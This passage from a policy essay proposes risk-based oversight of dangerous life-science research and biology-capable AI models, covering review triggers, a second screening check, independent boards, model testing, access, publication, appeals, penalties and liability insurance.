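Published proposals disagree about whether rules should depend on who funds the research or on what it involves. The July policy applies mostly to federally funded research, as would the *Risky Research Review Act*, a US Senate bill introduced in 2025. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* proposes an agency that would oversee life-science research regardless of who funds it, including classified work. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would apply safety rules to every laboratory, including cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. Riskier work would face stricter rules.

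Basing oversight on the research itself is better than basing it on who funds the research, because the source of funding doesn't affect how contagious a virus is. But this would cover many small companies that have never dealt with a federal reviewer, so it is proportionate only if most of them have to do no more than answer a few questions.

Most computational work should stay exempt, but two exceptions seem justified. One is training a model on restricted data about dangerous pathogens, because nobody can recall the model once its developers publish the weights. The other is letting an AI system direct physical experiments, because it may choose an experiment that no reviewer has seen. Both exceptions go beyond the July policy and are inferences from the evidence on design tools and automation.

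Reviewers also need to follow a project after it starts. The biosafety specialist David Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, criticised American oversight for concentrating on federally funded research at the proposal stage. The July policy partly addresses this criticism by requiring researchers to keep reassessing their work and institutions to review approved projects at least once a year.

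The trigger for a review can be a list of pathogens, a description of dangerous outcomes, or both. The July policy describes outcomes. The Senate bill uses both, according to Congress Docket. It covers research that someone could misapply to threaten the public, and work that could make certain high-risk pathogens, such as Ebola, more harmful or more transmissible. Using both makes sense because a list is quick to check and a description can catch something new. A sensible version would send work on any pathogen on a short list straight to a first check and ask all other researchers a few plain questions.

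Those questions should also cover how the parts of a project work together. Chan and colleagues rate protein design as a moderate risk by itself, but a higher one when the user can also order DNA or have a machine run the experiments. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues likewise want thresholds for AI models and automated laboratories, both separately and in combination.

### Why most flagged projects are harmless

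Most research proposals flagged by a first check are harmless, as with the filters on AI models. Suppose researchers propose 10,000 projects a year, of which 10 are of real concern, and the check catches 95% of those 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.5 projects of real concern and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged projects are of real concern.

The invented figure is close to a real one. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that the US government had checked a few hundred projects on 15 listed pathogens and found that a handful needed special attention. If that means five out of 300, the share was about 1.7%. The list of pathogens had already served as the first check on these projects.

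Stopping every flagged project would therefore mostly stop harmless work. For example, 虎嗅网 reports that the 2025 suspensions affected antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen, as well as the tuberculosis projects.

A quick second check would avoid much of this. Suppose a scientist who knows the field spends two hours on each flagged project and has 14 days to answer, while a full review takes 40 hours of expert time and 90 days. The table compares a brisk second check, which clears 90% of the harmless projects and holds 95% of the dangerous ones for full review, with a cautious one, which clears 80% and holds 99%.

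| | No second check | Brisk second check | Cautious second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects in full review | 509 | 59 | 109 |
| Share of these that are of real concern | 1.9% | 15% | 8.6% |
| Expert hours | 20,400 | 3,400 | 5,400 |
| Total delay to harmless projects | 123 years | 31 years | 44 years |
| Dangerous projects missed, on average | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A second check is more valuable for preventing delay than for saving reviewers' time. Without one, harmless projects, including some vaccine projects, would lose a combined 123 years of working time. Even the 20,400 hours of reviewers' time would cost only about $4 million at $200 an hour.

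The cautious version looks best. It removes almost two-thirds of the delay and misses only about one more dangerous project every ten years. The brisk version saves a little more time but misses twice as many dangerous projects as a policy with no second check. Reviewers should therefore clear a project at this stage only when they can say why it is harmless.

### Who should review research?

The July policy's federal board only makes recommendations to funding agencies. The Risky Research Review Act would create a separate agency whose decisions would be binding, according to a statement on Capitol Releases from the bill's sponsor, Senator Rand Paul. The agency would also set minimum controls for any research it allowed.

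The argument for independent review is that an agency that wants to fund a project is a poor judge of its dangers. According to Reason, a health department panel operating under the 2017 framework reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. The panel may have been lenient, or researchers may have changed their riskiest plans before it saw them. The public had little means of telling which, and that is a good reason to have a board that is independent of the funder and publishes its reasons.

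The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* that reviewers should be free of agency bias and private financial interests. Taken too literally, that would exclude most people who understand the experiments, because so many of them have received NIH funding. A better rule would exclude anyone with a stake in the project under review or in a competing one.

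Others want a new agency. Texas A&M's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) would separate it from every department that funds, conducts or promotes life-science research, just as the United States separates oversight from promotion in some other risky industries. NTI (2025) also wants the agency to be independent, but describes it as an innovation hub with public-private partnerships. These aims partly conflict, because officials who depend on companies as partners may find it harder to refuse them.

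A briefing paper from the Federation of American Scientists argues that small fixes create an illusion of progress while the underlying problems get worse. It points to the Senate's DNA-screening bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which has a section that would make the White House plan how to consolidate the scattered authorities. A single agency would probably be better in the long run, but it would take years to build, and a small board with binding powers could start much sooner. The board would also need Congress to act. According to AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*, a Senate committee advanced the bill to create it in July 2025, but the bill has not become law.

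### Who should review AI models?

For AI models, the main disagreement is over who should test them and whether testing should be mandatory. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want mandatory tests before release, with standards set by a federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio would require independent tests only for models that the government buys or deploys, and would give legal protection to developers who submit to testing and fix the problems testers find. The Belfer Center would have the government define safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce them.

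Virginia is studying a voluntary version, in which developers could submit a model to an expert body and earn a seal of approval. That would help careful companies prove that they are careful, but it would do little about companies that don't take part, so developers of the most capable models need to be legally required to submit them.

Private auditors could grow faster than a government laboratory and pay the salaries that AI experts expect. But if developers choose their own auditors, they will tend to choose lenient ones. The government could avoid this by assigning each developer a licensed auditor and charging the developer a fixed fee. This proposal is inferred from the conflict of interest. It would still require officials who know enough to judge the auditors.

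### Benefits, access and publication

The July policy requires a full assessment of risks and benefits but gives reviewers little help in comparing them. It sets a clear standard only for urgent reviews, where potential benefits must exceed potential risks. Chan and colleagues' question about safer alternatives makes the comparison easier, because it implies that reviewers should credit a risky experiment only with what it would add to the best safer one. Suppose work with a dangerous virus would answer a question about a vaccine, and work with a harmless relative would give four-fifths of the answer. Reviewers should then weigh all of the extra risk of using the dangerous virus against only the remaining fifth.

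An approval should also specify who gets access to sensitive tools and data. The Federation of American Scientists favours basing access on risk and monitoring for unusual behaviour. SecureBio wants a national standard that denies unverified users advanced biological capabilities by default. GovAI's proposed biosafety requirement for users of high-risk models would fit this approach if it applied only to people who plan to handle pathogens.

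An AI company, a DNA supplier and a data archive may each vet the same scientist. A board could instead issue an approval that all of them accept for one named project. This would help small laboratories most, because they have the fewest people to fill in forms. It would also make a stolen approval more valuable, so each organization would need to confirm the approval with the board and provide only what the project requires.

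The July policy leaves most publication decisions to journals and encourages them to consider stricter review for sensitive manuscripts. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the researchers have finished the work, which was the problem with the bird-flu papers in 2011. Researchers and reviewers should agree on a publication plan before the experiment begins. Normally, the plan would be to publish everything. The few exceptions could follow the division that the Federation of American Scientists recommends for tests of AI models, with public findings for accountability and a protected channel for sensitive details. The board should also set a date for reconsidering anything it withholds, since details that are dangerous today may be common knowledge in three years.

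### Deadlines and appeals

A deadline is little use if nothing happens when officials miss it. While NIH's guidance on the July policy is late, flagged projects stay on hold, so the delay hurts the researchers.

What happens when a deadline is missed could depend on the stage. If nobody completes the second check within 14 days, the project could go ahead unless it involves something on the short list. Once a full review has begun, letting a project go ahead by default would be reckless, because about one in 12 projects at that stage is of real concern in the cautious version above. Instead, a named senior official could have two more weeks to decide and would have to publish the reason for the delay. These rules are suggestions, but some default of this kind is necessary if deadlines are to bind officials as well as scientists.

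The July policy has no appeals process. A researcher whose project is refused should be able to see the reasons and ask a different panel to reconsider within 30 days. Appeals would also improve the rules, because the board could publish each decision without its hazardous details. After a few years, scientists would have real examples to compare with their own plans.

### Audits and penalties

Random audits are a poor way to find dangerous projects that slipped through. In the example above, the first check clears about 9,490 projects a year, including an average of one dangerous project every two years. If the board audited 25% of the cleared projects, the most that the July policy allows, it would read about 2,370 files a year and find a missed project about once in eight years. Random audits can still deter people from lying, but reviewers would find more mistakes by concentrating on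 projects that use listed pathogens, restricted data or automated laboratories.

A proportionate policy should also include audits of the reviewers. The Senate bill provides for audits by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. Under the July policy, White House officials may compare a sample of studies to see whether agencies apply the rules consistently. A cheap addition would be to give two panels the same anonymous proposals and publish how often they disagree. If they disagreed on a third of the proposals, the definition would need rewriting.

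Penalties should depend on honesty. Under the July policy, a researcher can lose funding for up to five years for making a deliberately false statement, or for failing to recognise and report that her project has unexpectedly become dangerous. Deliberate falsehood deserves that penalty, but failing to recognise a danger may be an honest mistake about an ambiguous result, and punishing it severely gives researchers a reason not to look too closely. Texas A&M's *An Independent Bioresponsibility Agency for Safe and Secure Life Sciences Research* instead proposes combining stronger regulation with technical help and incident reporting that doesn't lead to punishment. A fair rule would protect anyone who reports promptly and stops work, and keep the five-year ban for those who lie or conceal information.

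### An expiry date

Under the July policy, the White House science office must review the rules at least every four years, but the rules stay in force even if the review is late or poor. NIH's draft biosafety policy would require each institution to give a written assurance that it will comply. The assurance would need NIH's approval and, unlike the July rules, would expire after four years.

The strictest research rules could expire on the same schedule unless officials publish evidence for renewing them. A complete lapse would be dangerous, because Congress or an agency might be too busy to renew a rule in time. So an expired ban could become a requirement for full review, and an expired requirement for full review could become a quick check. Officials should also be able to tighten rules early in response to new evidence. For example, a laboratory trial that showed large uplift would justify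 an immediate review.

### Three invented projects

A start-up has built an AI tool that designs enzymes for washing powder and paper-making, and wants to publish the weights. It trained the tool on public data about harmless organisms. The developers answer the first questions, and one answer triggers a second check because a few toxins are enzymes. A protein scientist reads the company's test results, finds no unusual ability with toxins, and clears the release within a week.

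Full review would fail the third step of the test, since it would delay a small company by three months and prevent almost nothing. The start-up would have to return only if it added sensitive data or connected the tool to an automated laboratory.

In the second case, a university team has an open-weight genome model whose training data excludes viruses dangerous to humans. The team wants to add restricted viral data to help vaccine makers anticipate how viruses will change. The July policy exempts this as purely computational work. The policy described here would send it to full review, because the benefit is real and nobody could undo the release.

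The reviewers first ask whether less sensitive data would be enough. The team shows that it would give noticeably worse predictions for two vaccines, which is a reason not to refuse the request. The board approves a separate version of the model, which stays on a secure server for approved vaccine researchers, while the original remains open. The team may publish its vaccine results and a general description of its methods, but not the new weights.

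The approval lasts two years. If tests then show that the added data gave the model no extra dangerous ability, the board should loosen the conditions. The team could appeal on the grounds that it can't afford a secure server, and the best solution would be for its funder to provide one.

In the last case, a company wants an AI agent to run experiments in a remote laboratory, day and night, to improve an enzyme used in a diagnostic test. The agent will choose each round of experiments based on the results of the previous one, so nobody can list the experiments for the board in advance.

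The board can instead approve limits under which the agent may use a fixed set of harmless organisms and materials, and a person must authorise anything outside that set. Chan and colleagues recommend human authorisation before safety-critical actions, limits on what an agent can do by itself, and full logs. GovAI calls for conditions under which an automated laboratory must stop for review. The laboratory's operator should enforce both the limits and the stopping conditions, because it controls the machines and can halt them even if the AI system malfunctions.

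This company could pass at the second check while it works with harmless organisms. If it later wanted to use a dangerous pathogen, it would need a full review, and the board might reasonably require a person to approve every experiment.

### Objections

The first check would still depend on judgement, and a cautious scientist may drop a project that reviewers would have cleared. Published examples help, but they can't cover every case. Tax authorities handle a similar problem by telling companies in advance how they will treat a planned transaction. A researcher could likewise send the board one page and get a binding answer within ten working days. The policy would still discourage some research, and the board could measure this by surveying scientists about work they had abandoned.

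Large companies will also have more influence over the rules than small ones. They can send staff to every consultation, and they may welcome paperwork that a rival can't afford. Incentives can add to their advantage. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest tax credits and preference in government purchasing for organisations that arrange independent audits and other safeguards, but a tax credit is worth little to a start-up with no profits. Direct payments for small developers' audits would be fairer. Tying the requirements to risk matters more, because a small company with a harmless product would then have almost nothing to comply with.

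Strict rules may push work abroad, and this objection is hard to answer completely. Only ten of the 10,000 projects in the example are of real concern, but moving those ten to a country with weaker oversight could increase the risk. Conditional approval is therefore often better than a ban, because it keeps the work where someone can inspect it. A few experiments, such as creating mirror organisms, are dangerous enough to refuse anyway, and countries need to act together on those. The July policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but 虎嗅网 reports that no government has yet formally outlawed such research.

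Finally, a review board would hold descriptions of the country's most worrying experiments, which thieves or foreign spies might want. The second check also reduces this danger, since only 109 detailed files would reach the board in the cautious version, compared with 509 without the check. The first form should ask about purpose and materials but not methods. For full reviews, members could read the sensitive parts on a secure system without keeping copies. The July policy already tells institutions to protect sensitive information, for instance with non-disclosure agreements. No arrangement removes the danger entirely, but the same details are already on the researchers' computers, which may be less secure.

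### Could liability and insurance do the job instead?

A government could write fewer rules and make those who cause harm pay for it. Daniel Irowa-Omoregie and Jake Jordan explain in NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* that people take more care when they know they may have to pay, and that insurers can reward safer practice through their prices and conditions. This would leave researchers free to find the cheapest way to be safe. Courts already hear claims against AI companies over other harms. In January 2026, for example, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot had contributed to a teenager's death.

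When biological research causes harm, it is hard to decide who should pay. One company may supply the AI model, another the DNA and a third the laboratory. The AI developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows the purpose, and the laboratory controls the experiment, so none of them has all the information. In the hypothetical remote laboratory case, a court would have to divide the blame among all of them. An outbreak may also spread to countries where none of them operates, and some losses may appear much later. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that research on responsible AI has paid much less attention to compensation and liability after harm than to prevention, particularly when the harm crosses borders.

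A more basic problem is that the harm could far exceed what a defendant could pay. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would do $800 billion of damage at $8 million per life, the value implied by Righetti's comparison of deaths with money. A company with $20 billion in assets could pay 2.5% of that before it went bankrupt. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it a reason to prevent only a small part of the harm, and a four-person laboratory would have even less to lose. A damages claim won't deter people who intend an attack.

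Insurance could help with the first problem by ensuring that money is available, but insurers need to know what they are covering. A post from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that liability has limited value against many of the most serious AI risks. Insurers probably can't model those risks accurately or persuade their customers to take meaningful precautions. Another LawAI post is more hopeful, arguing that how the new AI insurance market develops will strongly affect safety. That post, written by someone who works for a company that sells such insurance, also raises the possibility that insurers' checks will become box-ticking.

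Optimists about insurance have a good historical example. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how American fire insurers founded a standards body in 1896 that still writes model safety codes, which state and local governments usually turn into law. But fires are common, so insurers could learn which buildings burned and why. They have no comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* reports that smaller AI companies already adopt safeguards to get the insurance they need to win business customers, but that good risk models for the most advanced systems are still missing.

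Insurance is therefore better suited to ordinary laboratory accidents than to epidemics. An infected technician or a contaminated building produces a claim that an insurer can price, and insurers could learn from a few hundred such claims which precautions work. NTI has proposed bringing researchers and insurers together to agree on standards for reducing biological risk, which they could do without waiting for Congress to act.

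Liability law can also support testing. SecureBio's proposed liability protection would cover only developers that tested early and acted on the results. That condition is essential because a company that could get protection just by taking the test would have less reason to fix what the testers found. Even with the condition, someone harmed by a protected developer's model might have nobody to sue, so the government or an industry fund would have to compensate them.
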